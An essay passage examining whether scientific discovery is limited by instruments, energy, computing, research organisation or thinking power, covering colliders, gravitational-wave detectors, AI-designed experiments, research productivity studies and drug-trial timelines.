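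But scientists can also explore in directions that Rescher's examples leave out. Bednorz and Müller's copper oxide began to superconduct at around 30 degrees above absolute zero, and laboratories had been able to reach lower temperatures than that since 1898. What was new was the material's chemical composition. There are about 1.6 million ways to choose four elements out of 80, not counting different proportions, and a chemist can try many of them with an ordinary furnace. In 2004 Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov isolated graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, by peeling graphite with adhesive tape. Rescher could reply that the older level of technology was not yet saturated, but this claim is hard to test because nobody can tell that a level is saturated until discoveries stop.

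Better instruments don't always cost more. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to about $500 in 2022 because engineers found different ways to read DNA.

Rescher also thinks that physical limits such as absolute zero and the speed of light act as barriers, and that each step towards them is exponentially harder than the last. This describes some instruments reasonably well, but not others. Protons in the largest accelerator already travel within about three metres per second of the speed of light, but their energy, which is what matters to physicists, can still rise without limit. In 1995 physicists first made a Bose–Einstein condensate, a new state of matter, at 170 billionths of a degree above absolute zero. By 2021 a German group had used lasers, magnets and a drop tower to cool atoms to 38 trillionths of a degree, about 4,500 times colder. The energy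 involved was tiny by the standards of particle physics.

### Tools and ideas

The physicist Freeman Dyson also thought that people underrate instruments. Rickard's *Tool-driven Scientific Revolutions* reproduces a talk in which Dyson counts the scientific revolutions of the last five hundred years. He attributes seven to new concepts (those of Copernicus, Newton, Darwin, Maxwell, Einstein and Freud, plus quantum mechanics) and about twenty to new tools. According to Dyson, a new concept explains old things in a new way, while a new tool reveals new things that need explaining.

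Dyson chose not to list the twenty, so nobody can check the count, and some cases could be classified either way. His two examples are Galileo's use of the telescope and the discovery of DNA's structure by X-ray diffraction. James Watson and Francis Crick built models to fit measurements that Rosalind Franklin and others had made, so one could as easily credit the DNA discovery to an idea.

Even if Dyson's count is right, it supports only part of Rescher's argument. It is evidence that discovery needs instruments, but not that the instruments must keep getting bigger. Galileo's telescope was a tube with two lenses, and the X-ray equipment fitted in a room. Neither was very expensive, and both started revolutions because they were new.

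By 2012 Dyson held that science needs both ideas and tools. *Is Science Mostly Driven by Ideas or by Tools?* (Dyson, 2012) compares the historian Thomas Kuhn, who emphasised ideas, with the historian Peter Galison, who emphasised tools. In *Chemistry and Biology*, a response to that essay in Scientific American, the chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar suggests that tools matter most in the sciences of complicated things, where theory is hardest. Jogalekar's example is that predicting how a simple molecule will pack into a crystal was still far harder than growing the crystal by trial and error. AlphaFold has since made prediction much easier for proteins.

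### Colliders and the Planck energy

Particle physics fits Rescher's description better than any other field. Physicists study heavy particles by producing them in collisions, and heavier particles require more energy. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is a ring 27 kilometres around. Its collisions reach 13.6 trillion electronvolts (TeV), only about two millionths of a joule, but concentrated in two protons.

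The natural target at the far end of the energy scale is the Planck energy, √(ħc⁵/G), which combines the speed of light, the strength of gravity and the constant that governs quantum effects. It is about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ TeV, or about 900 trillion times the energy of an LHC collision. Near this energy, gravity between individual particles should become as strong as the other forces, and no tested theory describes what happens.

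The Planck energy is about two billion joules, roughly what a car's petrol tank holds, but it is hard to put it all into one collision. In a ring of magnets, the beam's energy is proportional to the strength of the magnets times the radius of the ring. With the LHC's magnets, a ring for Planck-energy collisions would be about 2,500 light-years around. Even a ring that size wouldn't work, because protons give off light as they turn, and at such energies they would lose far more energy than they carry.

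CERN's proposed next step is the Future Circular Collider (FCC), which would be two machines built one after the other in a 91-kilometre tunnel.

| Machine | What it collides | Collision energy | Construction cost | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LHC | protons | 13.6 TeV | already built | 2008 |
| FCC-ee | electrons and positrons | up to 0.365 TeV | CHF 15.3 billion | mid to late 2040s |
| FCC-hh | protons | about 100 TeV | CHF 18.9 billion more, without detectors | after about 2070 |
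| Planck energy | | 12,000,000,000,000,000 TeV | | |

Together the two machines would cost about CHF 34 billion, excluding staff and the second set of detectors. They would give physicists collisions about seven times as energetic as the LHC's, a gain of less than one of the fifteen powers of ten. The energies come from Superinteressante's *Comitê oficializa planos de construir o maior acelerador de partículas do mundo* (2026), and the cost of FCC-hh comes from the *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (2025).

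FCC-ee wouldn't raise the energy. Electrons have no known parts, so their collisions are much cleaner than those of protons, and physicists would use them to measure the Higgs boson very precisely. This still counts as escalation in Rescher's sense, because he includes exactness of measurement among the things that get harder. According to the *Comparative evaluation of future collider options* (2025), 40 per cent of the collider's cost is civil engineering, mostly the tunnel.

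CERN (2026) announced in May that its Council had adopted FCC-ee as the preferred successor to the LHC and would try to reach a decision by 2028. The LHC is due to shut down permanently in 2041. Swissinfo's *Can CERN's $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?* reports that member states should cover about half the cost and that private donors have pledged €860 million. Even if the European Union contributes the €3 billion CERN hopes for, the project would still be roughly CHF 4 billion short. CERN's fallback is a version with a lower top energy and two detectors instead of four, which would save about 15 per cent. In October WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) reported that Germany, the largest contributor, doubted whether the project was affordable. China has postponed a decision on its own rival collider until 2030.

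In 1993 the US Congress cancelled a machine of this size, the Superconducting Super Collider, an 87-kilometre ring already under construction in Texas. Canelli (2026), in *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*, recalls that American physicists were sad about it for years.

Electricity is a small part of the problem for particle colliders. FCC-ee would cost about CHF 600 million a year to run, of which electricity accounts for only about 100 million. The larger obstacles are the tunnel, the magnets and getting many governments to agree to pay. Magnets alone account for more than half of FCC-hh's estimated cost, because they have to be about twice as strong as the LHC's and nobody yet makes such magnets in quantity. The price of exploring higher energies therefore depends partly on materials science, and a cheap superconductor that was easy to wind into coils would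 help particle physicists more than cheaper electricity.

We also don't know whether a bigger collider would find anything new. Before the LHC, theorists could show that something had to appear at its energies, because without the Higgs boson or a substitute, their equations gave probabilities greater than one. They have no such guarantee for a 100 TeV collider. There could be new particles just above the LHC's reach, or none until energies ten billion times higher. Rescher assumes that phenomena are as plentiful under extreme conditions as under familiar ones, but this is least certain where the technological escalation is steepest.

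### Reaching further without more energy

Scientists can study conditions that their instruments don't create. No human machine could make black holes merge, but LIGO detected a merger in 2015 by measuring a change in the length of its four-kilometre arms of less than a hundredth of the width of a proton. About 20 watts of laser light entered the detector, and mirrors built this up to about 100 kilowatts by bouncing the light back and forth.

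Physicists can make such a detector more sensitive with a brighter laser, because more light particles give a steadier reading. They can also use "squeezed" light, which moves some of the minimum uncertainty set by quantum mechanics out of the property that the detector measures and into one that matters less. At high frequencies, a squeeze that halves the noise power improves sensitivity as much as doubling the laser's power. LIGO has used squeezed light in its observing runs since 2019.

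LIGO still took decades and cost about a billion dollars, and designs for its successors have arms ten times longer. Gravitational-wave detectors are therefore escalating in scale too, but physicists opened a completely new range of observation before that escalation began.

Laboratory-sized experiments can also test for particles that no collider can make. If the charge inside an electron were slightly off-centre, an electric field would tilt the electron. Known particles would make the offset far too small to detect, but many theories of new, heavy particles predict a larger one. In 2023 physicists at JILA in Colorado trapped charged molecules for up to three seconds at a time and looked for the tilt. They found none, to a precision that rules out many theories with new particles above 10 TeV, beyond the LHC's direct reach. However, the method is sensitive only to particles that treat matter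 and antimatter differently, and detecting an offset would show that something new exists but not what it is.

Experiments on proton decay probe even higher energies. Some theories unite the forces of nature at around 10¹³ TeV, nearly a trillion times the energy of an LHC collision, and predict that protons occasionally fall apart. Since 1996 physicists in Japan have watched 50,000 tonnes of very pure water in the Super-Kamiokande detector for such a decay. They have seen none, so a proton must last more than 10³⁴ years on average. Earlier detectors of the same type had already ruled out the simplest of the theories.

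In all these cases physicists replaced energy with something else, such as precision, a large quantity of material, or patience. This seriously weakens the idea that progress must follow the energy of the largest machine, but it does little to weaken the broader claim that discovery needs physical access. Super-Kamiokande's physicists have waited thirty years and cannot find the answer by thinking alone.

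### Experiments that AI designed

If ingenuity can replace energy, AI might help by supplying much more ingenuity. Physicists have long used computers to tune the settings of an apparatus. More ambitious programs also choose the parts and how to connect them. *Designing physics experiments with artificial intelligence* (2026), published in Nature in September, reviews this work. Techno-Science, a science news site, reports that the review covers quantum optics, particle detectors, neutrino antennas and gravitational-wave detectors, and that in several studies the programs' designs matched or beat those of specialists. Physicists then built some of these designs.

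Software has suggested a way to make gravitational-wave detectors more sensitive. Quanta Magazine reports that the physicist Rana Adhikari and colleagues gave a set of components to a program that Mario Krenn had first written to design tabletop experiments with light, and let it connect them in any way. One of its designs added a three-kilometre ring in which light circulates before it reaches the detector. The team took months to understand why this helped, and concluded that the program had probably rediscovered a way to reduce quantum noise that Russian theorists had worked out decades earlier. They estimated that LIGO would have been 10 to 15 per cent more sensitive with this design.

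*AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light, describes Urania, a stronger program that Krenn's group and LIGO physicists developed later. In simulations, Urania's best designs for future detectors increased the volume of space in which astronomers could see some events by up to 50 times, equivalent to seeing nearly four times further. But nobody has built one of these detectors, and a kilometre-scale detector takes many years to build however good the design is.

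Tabletop designs get built much sooner. In 2024 Xiao-Song Ma's group in Nanjing, with Krenn and others, used an approach suggested by Krenn's software to link the quantum states of independent photons without the joint measurement that the standard method requires. *Meta-design* (Gragera Garcés, 2026) describes a language model that writes general blueprints, each covering a family of experiments. Some of the blueprints are for quantum states that physicists hadn't known how to make.

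Computers can help physicists search more designs for large particle detectors. *AI-assisted design of experiments at the frontiers of computation* (2025) explains that physicists used to simulate only a few values of a few design parameters. Collisions are random and no formula gives the probability of each result, so each extra design required a new batch of simulated data. Learned models can estimate the results between the simulated designs, which makes it feasible to search many more. In *GRACE*, Hill and Ryoo (2026) use an AI agent that reads a paper about an experiment, builds a simplified simulation of it and looks for better shapes and materials. All of its tests were simulations. Building a large detector can still take a decade and needs several countries to share the cost.

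AI agents have also begun to get more out of existing equipment. *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026) describes six projects at the University of Maryland. In one, agents set up a spectrometer on live hardware. In another, they helped design a waveguide that is ready to manufacture. The most relevant project here is a program for analysing images of tiny magnets. A basic limit on how sharply light can focus had blurred the images too much to show which way each magnet pointed, but the program worked out the directions. The images contained information that nobody had extracted, although Rescher would probably say that they had reached their level of saturation.

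Human thinking has produced similar savings in the design of the largest machines. Engineers cut the expected power needs of FCC-ee, a proposed particle collider, by almost 45 per cent between 2020 and 2024, according to the *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report*.

### The energy that computing uses

Replacing instruments with simulation or machine reasoning would still require energy and materials, because computers need both. FCC-ee, a particle collider proposed at CERN, would use slightly more than 1.2 terawatt-hours of electricity in an average year. The *Physics Briefing Book* (2025) gives figures between 0.7 and 1.9 terawatt-hours for it and its rivals. El Capitan, a supercomputer at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California that became the world's fastest in 2024, draws about 30 megawatts, or about 0.26 terawatt-hours a year. AI companies now build data centres that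 draw a gigawatt. Running one all year uses nearly nine terawatt-hours, about seven times as much as FCC-ee would.

In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM worked out the minimum energy needed for ordinary computing. When a computer erases a bit by setting it to 0, two possible states become one, and thermodynamics requires the computer to release heat into its surroundings to compensate. The minimum is kT ln 2 per bit, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Cooling the chip doesn't help on Earth, because the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the chip saves.

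Today's machines use far more energy than this minimum. El Capitan uses about 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ joules for each FLOP, counting memory, wiring and everything else. If one FLOP involves erasing about 10,000 bits, which is only a rough guess, the minimum is 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per FLOP, and El Capitan uses about 600,000 times that. Engineers probably can't close most of that gap, because a switch that used so little energy would make constant errors. In 2023 Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that conventional chips could become only about 200 times more efficient.

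The astronomers Greg Laughlin and Fred Adams, with colleagues, estimated that growth in computing could require all the power that reaches the Earth in about a century, according to Centauri Dreams' *A Black Cloud of Computation* (2021). A rough calculation shows how this could happen so soon. In 2024 the world's data centres used 47 gigawatts on average, according to the International Energy Agency. Sunlight delivers about 170 million gigawatts to the Earth, nearly four million times more, which is enough for computing to double 22 times. Making chips 600,000 times more energy-efficient would allow another 19 doublings. If the world's computing doubled every two and a half years, it would reach this limit in about a hundred years. If it doubled every year, it would take about forty.

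Exponential growth in computing therefore has to end fairly soon by historical standards. The calculation isn't a forecast, since nobody would give all the world's sunlight to computers. Simulation on Earth is limited too, because 41 doublings of computing would add only 41 particles to the hardest exact calculations.

Reversible computing is one possible way around this limit. A reversible computer can run every step backwards, so it erases almost nothing. Engineers have built only small demonstrations. Sandberg (1999) points out in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* that even a reversible computer has to correct errors, which means erasing the record of them.

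### A civilisation with a star's energy

Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, and the Sun gives off about 20 trillion times that much. Would a far-future civilisation that could use the whole output of a star still be short of anything?

For simulation, Laughlin and Adams imagined a computer around an ageing star that is shedding its outer layers. The star would supply the energy and the carbon-rich dust for the components. The computer could perform up to 3 × 10⁵⁰ bit operations a second, though it would need rebuilding about every 300 years. At that rate, it would perform about 10⁶² operations over the roughly 10,000 years that this stage of a star's life lasts.

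If the computation needed for a simulation grew as the cube of the system's size, this computer could simulate a system tens of billions of times larger than El Capitan could in a year. If the computation doubled with each added particle, it could simulate only about 200 particles, so solving the 1,024-site Hubbard model exactly would still require a better method or a quantum computer.

The best radius for Laughlin and Adams's computer is about 220 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, so a signal would take around thirty hours to travel from the centre to the edge. Its size wouldn't make its individual switches any faster either. Sandberg puts the limit for molecular switches at about 10¹⁵ changes a second, because beyond that the energy of each change would break the molecules apart. So a star's energy would allow many runs of a process at once, but if each step has to wait for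 the one before, no run would be faster than on a small computer.

Instruments could draw on 13 powers of ten more energy than today, but the Planck energy is 15 powers of ten above what today's colliders reach. A straight accelerator avoids the energy losses of a ring, but one that reached the Planck energy with the strongest conventional designs would be about 13,000 light-years long. Accelerators that push particles with plasma waves have produced forces about a thousand times stronger over short distances, which would cut the length to 13 light-years. The particles would also have to pass within about 10⁻³⁵ metres of each other. Even with beams a billionth of a metre wide, almost all of them would miss, and on a rough estimate each useful collision would use several years of the Sun's output.

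This civilisation would probably learn more by observing the early universe than by colliding particles. Shortly after the Big Bang, particles may have collided at energies not far below the Planck energy, and gravitational waves from that time may still be crossing space. Astronomers are already looking for traces of these waves in the oldest light in the sky, with telescopes that cost far less than a collider.

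## Is the limit how research is organised?

Far more people work in research today than in the mid-twentieth century, but technological progress, as economists measure it, hasn't sped up. One explanation is that the easy findings have already been made, as Rescher argued about natural science. Another is that each additional researcher adds less thinking power than the last. A third is that universities, companies and governments organise research badly. The difference matters because people can change how research is organised, but not how hard the remaining findings are to make.

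### More researchers for the same progress

In *Are ideas getting harder to find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues measure research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it. They estimate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly educated worker.

Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The growth rate has been roughly steady since the early 1970s, but sustaining it now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then. Research productivity in chips has therefore fallen to less than an eighteenth of its old level, halving about every ten years. They also found declines in the other industries, products and firms they studied.

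Bloom and colleagues' result depends on treating steady percentage growth as normal. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* calls this an odd baseline. By its count, chips have gone through about 25 doublings and are some 32 million times denser than in the early 1970s, so the next doubling adds 32 million times as many transistors as the first one did. If 18 times as many researchers achieve that, each adds nearly two million times as much as a researcher did then. Economists have a reason to prefer percentages, because many models of economic growth assume that a fixed number of researchers can keep growth steady. Bloom and colleagues show that this assumption is wrong, but they don't show that a typical researcher discovers less.

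It also doesn't explain the fall. Transistors get physically harder to shrink as they get smaller, which fits the idea that easy findings run out. But the same numbers would appear if the newer researchers were less able, or if rival companies were duplicating one another's work. The chip industry also treated Moore's law as a target and hired whoever it needed to meet it. In *against the burden of knowledge*, the blogger Maxwell Tabarrok compares research to a car that burns more and more fuel without speeding up. The car may be climbing a hill or its engine may be wasting fuel, and you can't tell which from its fuel use alone.

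### Has the average researcher become less able?

Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, attribute a substantial part of the fall to the lower average ability of newer researchers. The share of American workers in research has tripled since the 1960s. If the people best suited to research were already doing it, the newcomers would be worse at it on average. Ekerdt and Wu estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49 per cent between 1960 and 2017.

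Ekerdt and Wu inferred ability from earnings. As the share of workers with a college degree rose from about 10 to 37 per cent, pay among graduates became more unequal, which they take as a sign that less able people were joining the graduate workforce. They also used a survey that followed the same graduates over several years. Researchers who left for other work had been earning about 8 per cent less than those who stayed, while graduates who moved into research had been earning about 20 per cent more than the colleagues they left behind. This suggests that people on the borderline of a research career are less able than the average researcher. In the model of career choice that Ekerdt and Wu fitted to these patterns, most of the fall in researchers' ability comes from the expansion of college education.

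In an appendix dated July 2026, Ekerdt and Wu add evidence from patents. The early patents of inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s had roughly 40 per cent fewer citations than those of inventors who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year. Ekerdt and Wu caution that the later inventors may have been just as able but had more to learn.

Earnings are an imperfect guide to ability, since pay can become more unequal for many reasons and the market doesn't reward discoveries in proportion to their importance. Even if the estimate is right, it explains only part of the fall. If the average chip researcher were half as able as in the early 1970s, the eighteenfold increase in researchers would still mean that research talent had grown ninefold while the rate of progress stayed the same.

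Under this explanation, though, the outlook is fairly hopeful, because the fall in average ability should end once the share of workers in research stops rising. In a common type of economic model, accounting for this fall raises the predicted long-run growth rate by a factor of 1.85. The fall also implies that thinking power has grown much more slowly than the number of researchers.

### The burden of knowledge

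Researchers also have to learn what earlier generations discovered before they can add to it. *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (Jones, 2008) argues that this takes longer as knowledge accumulates. Inventors can respond by studying for longer, which leaves less time for inventing, or by learning a narrower field, which forces them to work in teams. For example, the microprocessor began as Ted Hoff's idea, and Stan Mazor helped to develop it. Neither of them knew how to turn the design into a working chip, so they needed Federico Faggin to do it.

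Jones tested the argument on 2.1 million American patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Patents don't list birth dates, so Jones looked inventors up by name and postcode on a public website and found ages for about 56,000 of them. Their age at first patent rose by about eight months per decade. Inventors working alone also became about 6 per cent less likely per decade to switch fields between one patent and the next. Jones later found that inventors are productive for a shrinking part of their lives (*Age and Great Invention*, 2010).

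These trends have other possible causes. Universities may lengthen doctorates because students are cheap labour, and teams may have grown because travel and communication became easier. Jones's comparison between fields is therefore better evidence. He estimated how much knowledge each patent built on by counting the patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. Inventors in fields with more accumulated knowledge worked in larger teams and switched fields less often, a difference that easier travel doesn't explain.

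Inventors' average age at first patent was about 29 in almost every field. Jones argues that few people would enter a field that required many more years of study for the same income, so people in fields with more to learn study for about as long as everyone else but learn a narrower part of the subject.

Jones gives strong evidence that the burden of knowledge exists, but doesn't show how much of the slowdown it causes. In his model the burden affects economic growth in much the same way as running out of easy ideas, so we can't tell the two apart from growth figures. A new theory can also lighten the burden by replacing old detail with something simpler, as Copernicus's did in astronomy. If the burden is a large part of the problem, research is short of thinking power, specifically people who know enough to work at the frontier. Better organised education could relieve some of this shortage.

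### Large fields that keep citing the same papers

Scientists also have to notice one another's discoveries. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They found that when a field publishes more papers each year, a larger share of its citations goes to papers that are already highly cited.

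| Papers published in the field per year | Electrical engineering: share of citations going to the top 1% of papers | All fields: share of new papers that score as disruptive |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | | 49% |
| 10,000 | 8.6% | 27% |
| 100,000 | 16.7% | 13% |

A paper gets a high disruption score if later papers tend to cite it without also citing the work it built on. In large fields, the list of the 50 most-cited papers hardly changes from year to year. Chu and Evans suggest that overloaded readers and reviewers judge new work by its relation to papers they already know, which makes unfamiliar ideas hard to publish. They also suggest that so many new ideas compete for attention at once that none spreads far.

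On this account the bottleneck is attention, and adding more papers could make it worse. But Chu and Evans acknowledge that their analysis can't rule out other causes. A young field may try many approaches, settle on one that works, then grow and keep citing the same foundations. In that case a stable list of famous papers is a sign of success. Chu and Evans found that a field's size still mattered after they allowed for the passage of time, which is some evidence against this explanation. The disruption score can also fall even if science hasn't changed. Modern papers have longer reference lists, so a later paper is more likely to cite something on the list by chance, which lowers the score.

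### The cost of coordination

None of these studies measures organisation directly, but we can see some of its effects in where projects wait. NASA began designing the James Webb Space Telescope in the mid-1990s and launched it in December 2021. Some of that time went on inventing things, such as a folding mirror, but in 2010 an independent panel blamed the delays and extra costs on budgeting and management, not on technical problems. Astronomers have had to queue for the telescope since it opened, and for its fourth year of observations they asked for about nine times as many hours as were available.

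Applying for funding also takes researchers' time. Danielle Herbert and colleagues estimated that Australian scientists spent about 550 working years writing the 3,727 proposals they sent to the country's main medical research funder in 2012. The funder rejected about four in five. Some of the effort may have improved the projects, but most of it produced no research.

Sharing data also takes time. In *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem*, Channing and Ghosh (2025) cite a project that took 329.5 hours over six months to make nine files from a public cancer-imaging archive compatible with one another. They blame the incentives, because universities give researchers little credit for preparing data that others can use. They contrast this with the CASP contest, which gave researchers on protein structure a shared problem and shared scoring.

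### Testing a drug

Drug development shows how biological and institutional delays combine. After testing a promising molecule on animals, a company runs three phases of human trials. Phase I checks safety in a small group, phase II looks for an effect in perhaps a few hundred patients, and phase III compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment, often in thousands. In 2010 Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly estimated the time, cost and pass rate of each stage from Lilly's records and figures from other large companies.

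| Stage | Years | Cost per candidate | Pass rate | Biological delay | Institutional delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and refining a molecule | 4.5 | $13.5 million | 51% | Tests on cells and animals | Little |
| Animal safety tests | 1 | $5 million | 69% | Waiting for slow-acting harm | Permission to test on people |
| Phase I | 1.5 | $15 million | 54% | Raising the dose gradually | Ethics review and hospital contracts |
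| Phase II | 2.5 | $40 million | 34% | Waiting for the disease to respond | Recruiting patients |
| Phase III | 2.5 | $150 million | 70% | Waiting for the disease to respond | Recruiting at many hospitals |
| Approval and launch | 1.5 | $40 million | 91% | None | Regulators' review, preparing for sale |

The whole process of developing a drug takes 13.5 years, and about 12 per cent of the drugs that enter human trials reach the market. Paul and colleagues put the cost per approved drug, including failures, at about $870 million, or $1.8 billion counting the return investors could have earned elsewhere.

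If AI made the first stage instant, nine years would remain, so development would be only 1.5 times faster. But better thinking could also reduce failures. Raising the phase II pass rate from 34 to 50 per cent by choosing better biological targets would cut the full cost from $1.8 billion to about $1.3 billion, because companies would need to put fewer drugs into trials for each success.

Most of the time it took to test and approve the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab was spent waiting for people and institutions rather than for biology. Researchers recruited 1,795 people between March 2019 and March 2021, partly during the pandemic, and treated each of them for 18 months because the disease progresses slowly. They announced the results in September 2022, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave full approval in July 2023. The whole process took 52 months, 34 more than the treatment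 period. Some of those 34 months were unavoidable, since patients at the right stage of the disease take time to find and somebody has to check the data.

Part of the institutional delay is also deliberate, because waiting saves money. A company could start phase III before it has the phase II results, but at the pass rates in the table it would then run phase III on about 4.6 drugs for each one approved, instead of 1.6. That would cost roughly $450 million more per approved drug.

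During the pandemic, governments and companies spent more money to get vaccines sooner. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020, thanks to years of earlier research. Pfizer and BioNTech had a vaccine in use by December. The companies overlapped the trial phases and manufactured doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. They still had to wait three or four weeks between a volunteer's two doses, and then until enough volunteers had caught the virus to compare the vaccine and placebo groups. This took months because infections were common, and could take years for a rarer disease.

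### Four things that reasoning may not supply

In October 2026, DeBardeleben considered what would happen if machines became better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly all scientific work that can be done on a computer. Research would then run short of four other things, a change DeBardeleben calls the "scarcity inversion".

One part of organising research is selecting which questions and proposals deserve more work. Judging proposals one at a time isn't enough, because they may all look good while depending on the same mistaken assumption. DeBardeleben therefore thinks laboratories should reserve some capacity for experiments that could prove the rest of their programme wrong.

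Physical access would also be scarce. It includes time on an instrument, but also preparing specimens, passing safety reviews and recording the conditions of each measurement. Automated laboratories help most with standard procedures, and much less with unique observations or very large machines.

Validation means working out which claims the evidence supports. A model can produce a detailed answer in seconds, but the measurements needed to support it may take weeks. Having several models check one another is of limited help, because models trained on similar data can make the same errors.

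The last is accountable choice, because somebody has to set priorities and decide whether a risk is acceptable. DeBardeleben argues that an institution must take responsibility for these decisions, because an AI agent's future doesn't depend on how it behaves the way a person's career does.

Researchers report a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, which we would expect if this inversion had begun. But DeBardeleben raises the serious objection that selection and validation are largely forms of reasoning, so capable machines should make them easier too. DeBardeleben answers that a limit remains wherever a task depends on something reasoning can't provide, such as missing measurements, an institution's authority or public legitimacy.

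This answer is convincing about physical access, but less so about selection and validation. In the AI research problems that Jaffe and Sherburn set, a machine already chose experiments more efficiently than human experts. Selection and validation would stay scarce only where they depend on new measurements or on somebody's authority, so the four shortages nearly reduce to a shortage of evidence from nature and a shortage created by people's decisions about who may approve what.

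DeBardeleben partly accepts that the second can change. Agents might carry out low-risk experiments without asking permission, while a separate review decides which results the programme accepts as evidence. Laboratories could then give agents more freedom as they prove reliable.

### How far institutions can change

There is good evidence that institutions can work much faster. In the early 1990s the FDA typically took about two years to approve a new drug. Congress then let it charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, and by the end of the decade approval usually took about a year. In March 2020 British researchers enrolled the first patient in a large trial of COVID-19 treatments nine days after drafting the plan. About a hundred days later they had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. They moved so fast because they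 kept the paperwork short and ran the trial in ordinary National Health Service hospitals.

Funders can also change how they support research. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared biologists backed by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which funds people instead of projects and tolerates early failure, with similarly accomplished biologists on ordinary government grants. The institute's scientists produced nearly twice as many papers in the most-cited 1 per cent, but also more papers that attracted little notice. The comparison may overstate the benefit of this approach, because the institute is also good at spotting promising scientists and gives them generous support.

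Some delays exist for good reasons. In 1960 the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey held up approval of the sedative thalidomide to ask for more safety data, which kept it off the American market. Elsewhere it caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. A faster process can be an improvement, but it can also mean that someone has decided to accept more risk.

Bad rules are also easier to identify than to remove. In surveys in 2005, 2012 and 2018, American scientists with federal grants said that administrative requirements took up 42, 42 and 44 per cent of their research time, despite repeated official efforts to reduce the burden. The fast changes mostly came in an emergency, when the harm from delay was obvious and one government or company could pay for the whole project. A new particle collider needs many governments to agree, and few voters notice the harm from delaying one.

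## What is the case that thinking power is the main limit?

People who see thinking power as the main limit on discovery make four claims. The first is that scientists often miss discoveries for years after the evidence is in. The second is that a better thinker would learn more from each observation. The third is that better thinkers would invent better instruments and choose better experiments, which would ease other limits, such as a lack of patients or permission. The fourth is that AI companies can now manufacture thinkers, which no university could do.

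### Discoveries that came late

If thinking is scarce, some discoveries should have come long after scientists had everything they needed to make them. One clear case is the idea of using fish oil to treat Raynaud's syndrome, in which the fingers turn white and numb in the cold. In the mid-1980s Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, compared two groups of papers that hardly ever cited one another. One group showed that fish oil makes blood flow more easily, and the other showed that people with Raynaud's tend to have unusually thick blood. In 1986, working only from published papers, Swanson suggested that fish oil might help them, which nobody seems to have proposed in print before. A small trial published in 1989 found that it delayed attacks in patients with the ordinary form of the condition, though not in those whose Raynaud's came with another disease.

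Another case is CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses. Amodei points out that biologists had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could repurpose it to edit genes. In 1987 a Japanese group reported an odd repeating stretch of DNA in a bacterium. In 2005 three groups noticed that the pieces between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, which suggested that bacteria keep a record of past infections. Experiments on bacteria used to make yoghurt confirmed this in 2007. In 2012 Emmanuelle Charpentier, Jennifer Doudna and their colleagues showed that they could aim one of the system's enzymes at almost any stretch of DNA.

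Lack of thought explains only part of that delay. Biologists could spot the match with viruses just by comparing sequences, but in 1987 they had sequenced too few viruses and bacteria to do so. Working out how the enzyme finds its target also took laboratory experiments, and the last important piece came in 2011. A cleverer biologist might have saved several years, but probably not all 25.

Sometimes an idea has to wait for an instrument that can test it. Copernicus's theory of 1543 implied that nearby stars should appear to shift slightly during the year as the Earth moves round the Sun, and that the size of the shift would reveal their distance. Astronomers looked for this shift for almost three hundred years before Friedrich Bessel measured it in 1838. The star he chose moves about a third of an arcsecond to either side, roughly a two-hundredth of what the naked eye can make out. More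 reasoning would not have produced that number without a telescope as precise as Bessel's.

Nobody knows which kind of delay is more common, because we notice delays only in hindsight and people who collect them tend to pick striking ones. *Think Twice* (2013), a blog post about AI and the pace of science, gives the example of the hot-air balloon, which first carried people in 1783 although the Romans had cloth and fire. But the Romans would also have needed a lot of cheap, light cloth and somebody willing to pay for it. Noah Smith's examples on Noahpinion point the other way. Max Planck took only a couple of years to explain the spectrum of light from hot objects, and Watson and Crick took about a year to work out the shape of DNA once the data were ready. If those cases are typical, a faster theorist would often save only a year or two.

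Amodei also relies on less direct evidence. A small number of biologists make the great discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and many of their projects began with little money. This suggests that skill matters more than luck or money, although making one discovery also helps a scientist attract funding and good students. Amodei's example of mRNA vaccines fits his case less well, because the inventors already had the idea and other scientists' failure to support them caused the delay.

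### Three frames of a falling apple

The best-known argument that people learn less from evidence than they could is a short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, *That Alien Message* (2008). In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars across the galaxy begin to brighten or dim, one each second. Scientists read the changes as ones and zeros and collect about four million bits in a month and a half. After ten years they receive a second batch, and then a third. They work out that each batch is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space and infer the laws by which the objects move. The aliens who sent the pictures are still trying to teach them the word for "rock" thousands of years later.

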